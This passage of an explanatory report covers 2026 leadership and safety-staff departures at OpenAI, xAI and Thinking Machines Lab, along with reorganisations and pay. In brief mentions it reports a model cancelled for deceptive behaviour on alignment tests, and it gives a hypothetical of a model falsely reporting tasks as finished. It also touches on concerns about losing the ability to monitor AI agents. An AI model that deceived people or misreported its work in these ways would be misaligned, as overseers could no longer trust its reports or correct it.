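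The importance of this closure depends on what the team did, and reporters disagree about that. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the successor to Superalignment. Platformer gives it the more modest role of promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Seven people with that role could hardly have replaced a research group that had been promised a fifth of the company's compute. We can therefore infer less about OpenAI's technical safety research from this closure than from Superalignment's, though OpenAI did lose a group whose job was to remind colleagues of the mission.

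### Four exits in July 2026

Four people who led safety or ethics work left OpenAI in July 2026. Achiam was the first to announce his departure, in the second week of the month, and set July 24 as his last day. He wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving, had thought about it for a long time, and felt the time was right. He had testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that Musk once called him a jackass during an argument about AI safety. According to 莊, colleagues including Dario Amodei then gave him a golden statue of a jackass, with an inscription urging him to keep being a jackass for safety.

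Chinese business coverage gave much more definite reasons for Achiam's exit than he did. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, presented it as a sign of a widening rift between commerce and safety, and cited industry observers who blamed preparations for a stock market listing. She also wrote that the February move had cost Achiam the power to review products before launch. That would be a surprising power for the leader of a seven-person team set up to promote the mission, and Achiam did not mention it. Losing his team may well have made him more willing to leave, but he did not say so.

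Wired reported on 10 July that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024, overseeing work on alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities. His departure was reportedly linked to a reorganisation of his department, and Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) observes that he had stated no disagreement over safety. The news came in the week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which by the company's own account showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models. Headlines that described a safety chief leaving amid a shake-up made it easy to connect the two events.

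Less is known about the other two. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, left in July, according to Axios, which gave no reason. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left the same month without any announcement, and the *Financial Times* made her departure public in August. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) listed her among several prominent leavers "as safety concerns mount", a phrase that describes the timing but not her motive. She had joined in August 2025 from Meta, where she was chief ethicist, and was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. Her work covered people's relationships with AI systems and the debate over machine consciousness. OpenAI had no replacement lined up and said several teams shared its ethics work.

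Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. The comparison fits the turnover, but the July exits are weak evidence of protest because none of the four people publicly criticised the company on leaving. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* made the same point, but argued that three such exits in a few weeks raised a fair question about who at OpenAI could say that a model had gone too far.

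### Where should a safety team report?

The reorganisation behind Heidecke's exit put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change to staff, and Glaese reports to him. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models much more often and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". He told Wired, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that it was important for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

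Suppose a model learns during training to report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. If testers discover this a week before launch, the company can add a filter, postpone the release or accept the fault. Safety researchers who work alongside the training team might notice it months earlier and change the reward that caused it.

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the faster releases, which put more pressure on anyone who wants to delay a model. The Next Web reports their argument that a safety team inside research has less independence and leverage to block a product. aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, considers this structure more important than the number of leaders who have left. If safety and research staff disagree, the dispute now goes to Chen, whose job is to produce new models. A safety chief who reported directly to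 the chief executive or the board could appeal to someone with less at stake in the launch date.

Both arguments can be right, because safety staff do two jobs. They need to work closely with a model's developers to fix it during training, but they also need some distance from those developers to judge whether it is fit for release. A company could put safety researchers inside the research department and leave the release decision to a separate body. OpenAI has such a body on paper, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has had the power to delay a release since September 2024. But the committee depends on staff for test results, so a reporting line that discourages bad news would weaken it too.

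It is also unclear how much changed in July. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI placed safety under a research leader. If so, Heidecke's department had already lost some of its independence before he left.

OpenAI's decision on 28 September to cancel the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal testing counts in Chen's favour. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Jain said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and had been more deceptive. So safety tests could still stop a launch under the new structure. But the company was under close scrutiny after the July incident, and safety staff and research leaders may not disagree about a model that fails so clearly. The critics worry about closer calls, where safety staff want a delay and research leaders don't, and outsiders rarely hear about those.

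### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report the next day, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

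The two accounts overlap more than the denial implies. Both describe senior people who are each responsible for one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ on whether this arrangement is still a team. Constantin argues that no single team now has a view of all the risks. According to OpenAI, Jain does, though she also runs the rest of safety. The company had hired a head of preparedness earlier in 2026 to deal with these risks, and Engadget found that person still on staff in July. The spokesperson's statement did not mention the post.

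### Robinson and the three dismissals

Unlike those who left quietly in July, David Robinson explained his resignation publicly, in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, overseeing them for 12 frontier releases, and had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. He argued that releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as models become more capable.

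Robinson described his resignation as joining "a parade of former colleagues", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. His job gave him an unusually complete view of what the tests found before each launch. But Heidecke, Agarwal and Bakalar had not said that they agreed with him, so his phrase should not be taken to include them. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold models back when necessary. For example, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before his essay.

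At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the July incident. He and Balesni also worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes before it answers. Wang helped lead the writing of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

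In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the company's norms as they then stood. Wang said she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He believed the real cause was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

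OpenAI's research leaders answered that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They declined to give details, and OpenAI says it keeps personnel matters private. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they were defending their reputations when they wrote it, so the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. It does show that safety researchers and their managers disagreed about how freely staff could talk to outside evaluators, at a time when OpenAI was promising those evaluators more access.

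The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is sending six people to work inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

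## Why have founders and top executives left OpenAI, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab?

In 2026 OpenAI closed some leaders' projects and reassigned other leaders' duties, and several of them left soon afterwards. At xAI, seven of Musk's eleven co-founders left within eight weeks of its merger with SpaceX. Thinking Machines Lab lost most of its founders to OpenAI and Meta. Few of these people criticised their employer on leaving, so their reasons are often harder to establish than those of safety staff such as Leike or Robinson.

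### OpenAI's research leaders

Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. On 25 September, chief technology officer Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced that they were leaving too. Sutskever had left in May, so OpenAI lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer in under five months.

In mid-2026, Murati gave her first interview since founding Thinking Machines Lab. She said that decision-making should not "hinge on one person" and called for checks and balances, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). She had also testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman was prone to "creating chaos". Both remarks are consistent with a dispute over how Altman ran OpenAI. But she made them more than a year and a half after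 leaving, while running a competitor, and she was reflecting on her time at OpenAI in general.

Jerry Tworek's reasons are much better documented. He spent nearly seven years at OpenAI and led its work on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. When he left in January 2026, he told his team he wanted "to try and explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. *Wired* reported that he had struggled to get resources for his next projects and had fallen out with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, over the direction of research. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) summarises that report and describes Tworek's new company, Core Automation. The company wants to build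 models that keep learning from use, unlike today's models, which stop learning when their training ends.

Tworek gave a fuller explanation in June to Krawiec, in *Polak rzucił pracę w OpenAI i stworzył biznes wart 4 mld dolarów*. He said that competition with Anthropic had become extreme, and that OpenAI's focus on it had left less room for large changes. In his view, anyone who thinks today's methods are only the beginning should leave a big, somewhat rigid company and try something new. This is consistent with his farewell and the *Wired* report. Tworek was not talking about safety, but his complaint resembles Leike's, since a company that puts most of its resources into the next product can leave too little for exploratory research as well as safety research.

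### OpenAI closes projects and changes its executives

OpenAI reorganized its senior management in early April 2026. Simo went on medical leave and Brockman took over her product work. Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to "special projects", and Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, was leaving to focus on recovering from cancer.

Three more OpenAI leaders announced their exits on 17 April. Kevin Weil ran OpenAI for Science, a research group that had released a model for biology and drug discovery the day before. Bill Peebles ran Sora, the video generator. Srinivas Narayanan was chief technology officer for business applications. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* describes the exits as "inseparable" from OpenAI's decision to shut down what its leaders called side quests.

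That explanation fits two of the three, Peebles and Weil. Sora's users had fallen from a peak of about a million to below 500,000, while it cost roughly $1 million a day to run, or more than $2 per user per day. OpenAI was due to close Sora's app and website nine days after Peebles announced his exit. It was also splitting Weil's group among other research teams. Neither man blamed the closures, and Peebles called his time at OpenAI "the honour and adventure of a lifetime". Narayanan, however, worked on products for businesses, which OpenAI was expanding. He said he was leaving to spend time with his family.

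Zoph rejoined OpenAI in January and was its head of enterprise sales when he left again in June. Simo, the executive who had recruited him, had been on leave since April, which may have made his position less secure. She gave up her full-time role in July.

Lightcap and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced their exits in the second week of August. Lightcap had joined in 2018 and was chief financial officer before becoming chief operating officer. He said he was leaving to "start something new" and believed in OpenAI "more than ever" (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Dresser, formerly chief executive of the messaging company Slack, had been at OpenAI for nine months. A week later Kaylin Voss, the vice-president for sales in the Americas, resigned after five months (The Information, *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*).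 She had also come from Slack and its parent company, Salesforce.

OpenAI then lost two leaders of its computing operations. Its data-centre chief left around the start of September, after the company divided his job among three executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Sachin Katti, who ran infrastructure and computing, announced on 14 October that he would leave to start something new. He had been at OpenAI for about a year and agreed to stay as an adviser. His successor, Uday Ruddarraju, previously ran infrastructure engineering at xAI, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 基础设施与 AI 算力负责人卡蒂离职*.

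### Exodus or replacement?

Axios cited people who described the August exits as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders before a stock market listing. OpenAI's handling of several changes supports part of that account. The company named Dali Rajic, the president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, as Dresser's successor the same week her exit became public. Lightcap had lost his old job four months before he left, and others had already taken over the data-centre chief's duties. OpenAI would probably have taken longer to replace valued executives who left unexpectedly.

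"Long-overdue" doesn't fit Dresser well, though, because OpenAI had hired her only nine months earlier. If she was performing badly, the company had either made a hiring mistake or changed its mind about what the job required. Brockman's public explanation was closer to the second. He praised her for leading the revenue team through "a formative period" and said that the way OpenAI deployed its technology was changing. The unnamed people had a reason to present the exits as planned, because investors dislike disorder before a listing.

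It is also too early to know whether the replacements have helped. OpenAI was still missing its revenue target in early December, but its new revenue chief had been in the job for only four months.

The replacement account does not help explain the cases of Narayanan, Tworek or Simo, who was ill. The word "exodus" suggests that people were leaving for a common reason, but the executives who left in 2026 gave many different ones. Some exits were also connected. Voss left a week after the boss she had worked with before, and Zoph left while the executive who had hired him was away. Counting each of these as a separate sign of trouble would give too much weight to a few decisions at the top.

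### How many of OpenAI's founders remain?

Only two of OpenAI's eleven co-founders, Altman and Brockman, still work at the company. Some counts include a third, Wojciech Zaremba, who left frontier research in March 2026 to join the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as head of AI resilience. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) dates the announcement of his move to 24 March. His work includes grants for biosecurity and for independent testing of AI models.

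According to *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), Zaremba had been at OpenAI for more than a decade, where he led its early robotics work and started the team that shapes ChatGPT's personality. He no longer helps to build its models, but he remains in the wider organisation and still speaks in support of its aims, so his move was not a break with OpenAI. That leaves two founders at the company and a third, Zaremba, at its nonprofit.

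### xAI loses all eleven co-founders

Kyle Kosic, an engineer, was the first of Musk's co-founders to leave, returning to OpenAI in April 2024. Fortune (2024) first reported his departure in late June. In the meantime, xAI had announced a $6 billion funding round, and its investor slides had prominently featured Kosic as a founding member. Christian Szegedy, a former Google researcher, left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left that August to start a venture capital firm, and Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease.

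SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. About a week later, Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, left within roughly a day of each other. By then, six of the twelve founders had left, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026), which counts Musk as a founder. Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang had also left by mid-March. Manuel Kroiss, who ran pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, told people that month that he was leaving. Ross Nordeen left on 27 March, and The Next Web published *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) the next day.

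Musk presented the departures from xAI as part of a reorganisation. He told staff in February that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. He also wrote on X that xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", according to *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* (The Decoder). In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being completely rebuilt, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

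The Next Web thought Musk's remark vindicated the founders, who had little reason to stay and rebuild a product that their own chief executive called a failure. But it could equally mean that he blamed the people who had built the company. Either way, it shows that he was unhappy with the results. He also admitted that month that xAI's coding tools were not competitive with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

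Musk probably did not plan all the exits. Pohlen had taken charge of Macrohard, an attempt to build an AI agent that could do any office job, only weeks before he left, and xAI reportedly paused the project when he went. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that Musk was searching rejected job applications for promising candidates and apologised to people xAI had turned away. A company that had deliberately removed its research leaders would normally have had successors ready, as OpenAI did for Dresser.

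The merger may also have encouraged people to leave for financial reasons. Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, notes that employees often leave after a merger, and that xAI's shareholders had reportedly received $250 billion in new shares. Staff who owned some of those shares had more money to start their own companies, and several did. But two former employees who spoke to Field anonymously also complained that xAI was always trying to catch up with competitors. One said that many colleagues were disillusioned with the company's sexual content and disregard for safety.

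These explanations are hard to separate because the merger, the reorganisation and the complaints about Grok all happened within a few weeks. Ba thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team. Wu wrote that it was time for his next chapter.

### Did xAI get rid of its safety team?

One of Field's sources, who left xAI earlier in 2026, said that the company had let its safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for things such as child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he told her. The other source, who had left before the reorganisation, said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

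Field checked the organisation chart that Musk published in February and found no safety team on it. The chart is limited evidence, because the new structure grouped staff by product and safety staff could have worked within those groups. Grok's public behaviour better supports the claim of weak review. In late 2025, Grok generated so many sexualised images of real people without their consent that governments around the world began to scrutinise xAI. The company later said it had updated Grok to block such images.

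The Decoder's headline linked the founders' exits to these safety concerns. But the complaints came from two unnamed former employees, and none of the founders has publicly cited neglect of safety as a reason for leaving.

If the claims in Devin Kim's June 2026 lawsuit are true, Ba is unlikely to have left xAI in protest at the neglect of safety. Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, says the company dismissed him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to present them to its leaders. He has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports his claim that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba, Kim's supervisor, rejected it.

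Kim agrees with Field's sources that xAI tested Grok too little, but they disagree about who was responsible. Field's second source blamed Musk. In his complaint, Kim blames Ba and says that Musk once had to intervene over the release of a coding model, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Kim has not proven his allegations in court, and neither xAI nor SpaceX had responded to them when the suit became public. Ba has returned to the University of Toronto, where he is an assistant professor.

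Musk's AI business also dismissed many less prominent employees. Bloomberg reported that xAI began a plan in March to cut up to 30% of its staff, dismissed some of them without notice, and had too few people in human resources to process new hires quickly. Arab48's *اضطرابات داخل "إكس إيه آي" مع رحيل مؤسسين وتحديات إدارية* (2026), an Arabic account of that report, adds that some employees doubted whether Musk's experience with cars and rockets carried over to AI models. In November SpaceX's AI group laid off about 60 people from the team behind Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

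### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab co-founders Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the lab's founding team. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed him because of his conduct. Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and that she dismissed him that Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Thinking Machines' concerns about him.

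*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) also quotes Simo as saying that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", so by OpenAI's account Zoph was dealing with a competitor before he lost his job. Both companies say that Murati dismissed him, but they dispute whether she had good cause or was reacting to his plan to leave. No public evidence settles this, and both companies had an interest in their own version, since Murati had just lost two co-founders and Simo was announcing a new senior colleague.

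Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons why young labs have trouble keeping researchers, besides the much larger pay packages at established companies. One is access to AI chips. A lab with few customers can devote most of its computing power to research, but it may not get enough chips because Nvidia gives priority to the companies that buy the most. Another is uncertainty about what the lab will sell. In January Thinking Machines had one product, Tinker. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with its staff said that unclear plans had frustrated some of them, though the problem had recently eased. At OpenAI, the three returning researchers joined Simo's product organisation instead of reporting to Chen, the head of research, which may mean they wanted to work on products.

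Meta took more of the founding team than OpenAI did. It reportedly began recruiting hard after Murati rejected its $1 billion offer to buy the company in mid-2025. By April 2026 it had hired five founding members, including the co-founder Andrew Tulloch and Joshua Gross, who helped build Tinker, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Thinking Machines also hired from Meta, including Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI programming framework PyTorch and replaced Zoph as chief technology officer.

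Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in late July. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than in any other period of her life, and that the stress and workload had become unsustainable. She had considered a narrower role at the company but decided it would not work, according to a Swedish report, Dagens PS's *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*. She then rejoined OpenAI, according to Ramesh (2026), *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*. OpenAI won back other people from Murati, but Weng said she wanted a more predictable job without a founder's responsibilities.

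With Weng's exit, four of Thinking Machines Lab's six co-founders have left, and only Murati and Schulman, the chief scientist, remain. The widely repeated figure of three departures comes from Business Insider's count in May, which Dagens PS still gave in July.

### The reasons people gave

The table gives one example of each common reason for leaving. The last column shows whether the explanation came from the person who left, their former employer or journalists.

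| Reason | Example | Where the explanation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Lilian Weng, Thinking Machines Lab, July 2026 | Her own public post |
| Family | Srinivas Narayanan, OpenAI, April 2026 | His own announcement |
| Closed project | Bill Peebles, OpenAI, April 2026 | Journalists, who connected his exit with the closure of Sora |
| New venture | Brad Lightcap, OpenAI, August 2026 | His own announcement, which did not describe the venture |
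| Rival offer | Joshua Gross, Thinking Machines Lab, by April 2026 | Journalists, who connected his move with Meta's recruiting |
| Dismissal | Barret Zoph, Thinking Machines Lab, January 2026 | Murati; OpenAI says he was already considering leaving |
| Dispute | Jerry Tworek, OpenAI, January 2026 | *Wired*, supported in part by his own statements |

Departing founders and executives most readily cite health, family or new ventures, which reflect badly on nobody. Journalists and employers supplied most of the explanations that involve failure or conflict. Tworek did cite a disagreement himself when he left, but he put it mildly. Counting only the reasons people give for themselves would therefore probably understate how often they leave after a dispute.

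Illness was an unusually prominent reason for departures in 2026. Yang, Rouch, Simo and Weng all left or stepped back for health reasons within about seven months. There is no evidence that work caused Simo's chronic illness or Rouch's cancer. Weng directly blamed her workload and Yang partly blamed his, so their explanations were partly complaints about how fast these companies expect people to work.

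### Founders who stayed

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still at the company in late November 2026, nearly six years after they started it. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* lists their jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei is president. Tom Brown runs computing, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Sam McCandlish is chief architect, Chris Olah leads research into how models work internally, and Jack Clark is head of public benefit.

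Some people count an eighth founder, Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since it began. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's listing documents describe him as "often referred to as a co-founder" but leave him out of the group that votes the founders' joint share. He still helps to lead Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm, so if he is included, all eight founders are still there.

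A fair comparison of the four companies has to account for their ages and treat chief executives consistently. The usual count for xAI leaves out Musk, while the one for OpenAI includes Altman, so the next table includes all the chief executives. The last column gives the constant yearly rate of loss that would have produced the same result. For example, a group of eleven that loses 14% of its members each year has about two left after eleven years.

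| Company | Founders | Still there | Period | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | Nearly 6 years, to November 2026 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 11 | 2 | 11 years, to December 2026 | 14% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | 2 | About 17 months, to July 2026 | About 53% |
| xAI | 12 | 1 | About 2 years and 8 months, to March 2026 | About 60% |

OpenAI's loss of nine founders is less striking when spread over eleven years. The yearly rate is 14%, the same as the attrition rate for its research staff in the earlier illustration. The founding groups are so small that one more exit at Thinking Machines Lab would change its figure a great deal. But the gap between Anthropic and the two youngest companies is too large for one person's decision to explain.

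Anthropic may have kept its founders because they already agreed with one another when they left OpenAI together. Thinking Machines Lab is a counterexample, since most of its founders had also worked together at OpenAI. Equal treatment may also have helped Anthropic keep its founders. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each held about 240 million shares before the listing, so none had reason to feel unfairly treated by the others. Wealth alone doesn't explain why founders stay, because xAI's founders left just as SpaceX was paying $250 billion for their company.

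Timing probably helped Anthropic too. It started in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT set off the competition for AI researchers, and was already a leading lab when the largest offers began. Meta was recruiting Murati's team within months of Thinking Machines Lab's launch.

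## How far do pay, poaching and new companies explain the departures?

Money explains well where departing researchers went and when they moved. It explains less well why they were ready to leave, and it is a poor explanation for those who gave up shares or took no other job in the industry. Some of the financial pull comes from rivals, who hire researchers directly or take on a startup's leaders in one deal. The rest comes from shares in companies that are about to list and from investors who will fund a famous researcher's company before it has a product.

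### Direct offers

The most aggressive offers came from Meta in the summer of 2025. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often personally approached people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*.

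Most of what the public knows about the size of these offers comes from people with a stake in how large they seem. Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few people in senior roles had offers that large, and that the sums were not just signing bonuses. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, on terms that are not public.

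Meta recruited Daniel Gross, SSI's chief executive, after failing to buy the company, much as it did with Murati's team. CNBC reported that Meta approached SSI in the spring of 2025 and that Sutskever refused to sell. Gross left at the end of June, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

Poaching can also make it harder for a competitor to raise money, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that Simo may have hired Zoph and his colleagues partly to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. If so, the disruption didn't last. The company was worth about $12 billion before they left, and ten months later it was close to raising money at a $40 billion valuation.

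Ordinary offers probably account for more exits than nine-figure ones. Microsoft reportedly hired about two dozen people from DeepMind. Jackson reports that in competitive cases, Microsoft offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million in shares on joining.

### Reverse acquihires

In a reverse acquihire, a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the startup. One of the clearest cases involves Noam Shazeer, the Gemini co-lead who left Google for OpenAI in June 2026.

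Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot at Google, but the company declined to release it. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. By 2023 investors valued the startup at $1 billion. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay for a non-exclusive licence to its language models, in a deal *The Wall Street Journal* later valued at about $2.7 billion. At the same time Google rehired both founders and took on about 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees. Character.AI used the money to buy out its investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion, and the remaining staff stayed on under an interim chief executive.

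The investors made a profit, and Google got the people it wanted without buying the company. A purchase of that size would normally have required Google to notify the American competition authorities and wait for their review. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid this.

The startup agreed to the deal and its investors profited from it, although on a list of departures it looks like two founders resigning. The episode also shows that paying to hire people doesn't guarantee they will stay, since Shazeer left Google less than two years after it brought him back.

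### Shares and the cost of leaving

Suppose an engineer joins a private company and receives $4 million in shares that vest over four years, and the company's value then triples. Her grant is now worth $12 million. After one year she owns a quarter of it, $3 million, and would forfeit the other $9 million if she left. A rival would therefore have to offer her more than $9 million to improve on what she would get by staying.

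Even a new grant of $9 million, if it vested over the usual four years, would bring her only $2.25 million a year, while staying would bring her $3 million. The rival would have to grant her $12 million to match that. If the share price holds steady, her reason to stay shrinks every year unless her employer gives her more shares.

| Time since joining | Value of shares she owns | Value she would forfeit by leaving |
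|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $3 million | $9 million |
| 2 years | $6 million | $6 million |
| 3 years | $9 million | $3 million |
| 4 years | $12 million | Nothing |

The $3 million she already owns can also keep her at the company while it is private. Private shares are hard to sell, and people with options commonly have about 90 days after leaving to pay for the shares, sometimes with a tax bill on gains they cannot yet turn into cash. Once the shares trade on an exchange, she can sell some of them to cover those costs. She would still give up $9 million by leaving, but she could live on the $3 million while she worked for a charity, started a company or did nothing.

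Actual grants at Anthropic have grown in value far more than this. Options on $1 million of stock granted in 2024 would on average be worth about $66 million once they vested, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. An employee halfway through a four-year vesting schedule would therefore forfeit about $33 million by leaving, and few rivals would replace that sum. The incentive to stay is much weaker for recent hires. Benson told CNN that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 would probably do better than a senior one who joined at the start of 2026, as Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports.

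Shares that keep people at one company also attract people from others. A researcher at Google can receive Alphabet shares, but these are very unlikely to rise sixty-six-fold, whereas shares in an unlisted company at least might. Google and Meta have responded with grants that vest quickly, which researchers can sometimes turn into cash within months, according to Kahn and Goldman. Researchers then choose between a fairly certain sum and a larger one they may never receive.

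When Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, they were joining a smaller and less valuable company. Weinberg notes that Anthropic had sales of only about $41 million in 2023 and that few well-known venture capital firms had invested in it. Leike's and Schulman's shares have since become very valuable, but that is weak evidence of why they moved.

### Money for a new company

Investors now offer well-known researchers more than most employers can. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, a company's first large investment, and is now worth $5.1 billion, according to Nolan. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 22% of the company and left most of the rest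 to Silver and his colleagues.

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years, having become its chief scientist. Three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left with him to found Discovery Loop, which builds AI to do research in science, engineering and machine learning. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, announced on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion. That was about $28 million for each of its 43 employees. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of the investors.

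Dean also wrote that Discovery Loop received thousands of job applications within a day of its launch, and that it already runs experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. He was recruiting at the time, so he had reason to make the company sound attractive. But if his account is accurate, Discovery Loop does not have the shortage of chips that makes researchers wary of other young labs.

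Large funding rounds can outweigh unvested shares, even at Anthropic. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers left after barely a year to found Mirendil, which plans to sell AI that improves AI research, and raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion. On a four-year vesting schedule, they would have forfeited about three-quarters of their original grants, but they got a large stake in the new company.

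Departures to new companies tend to come in groups. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that an unusually large number of DeepMind researchers were setting up companies "and bringing some of their friends with them". The four well-known people who left Google for Discovery Loop are one example.

### What DeepMind's staff said

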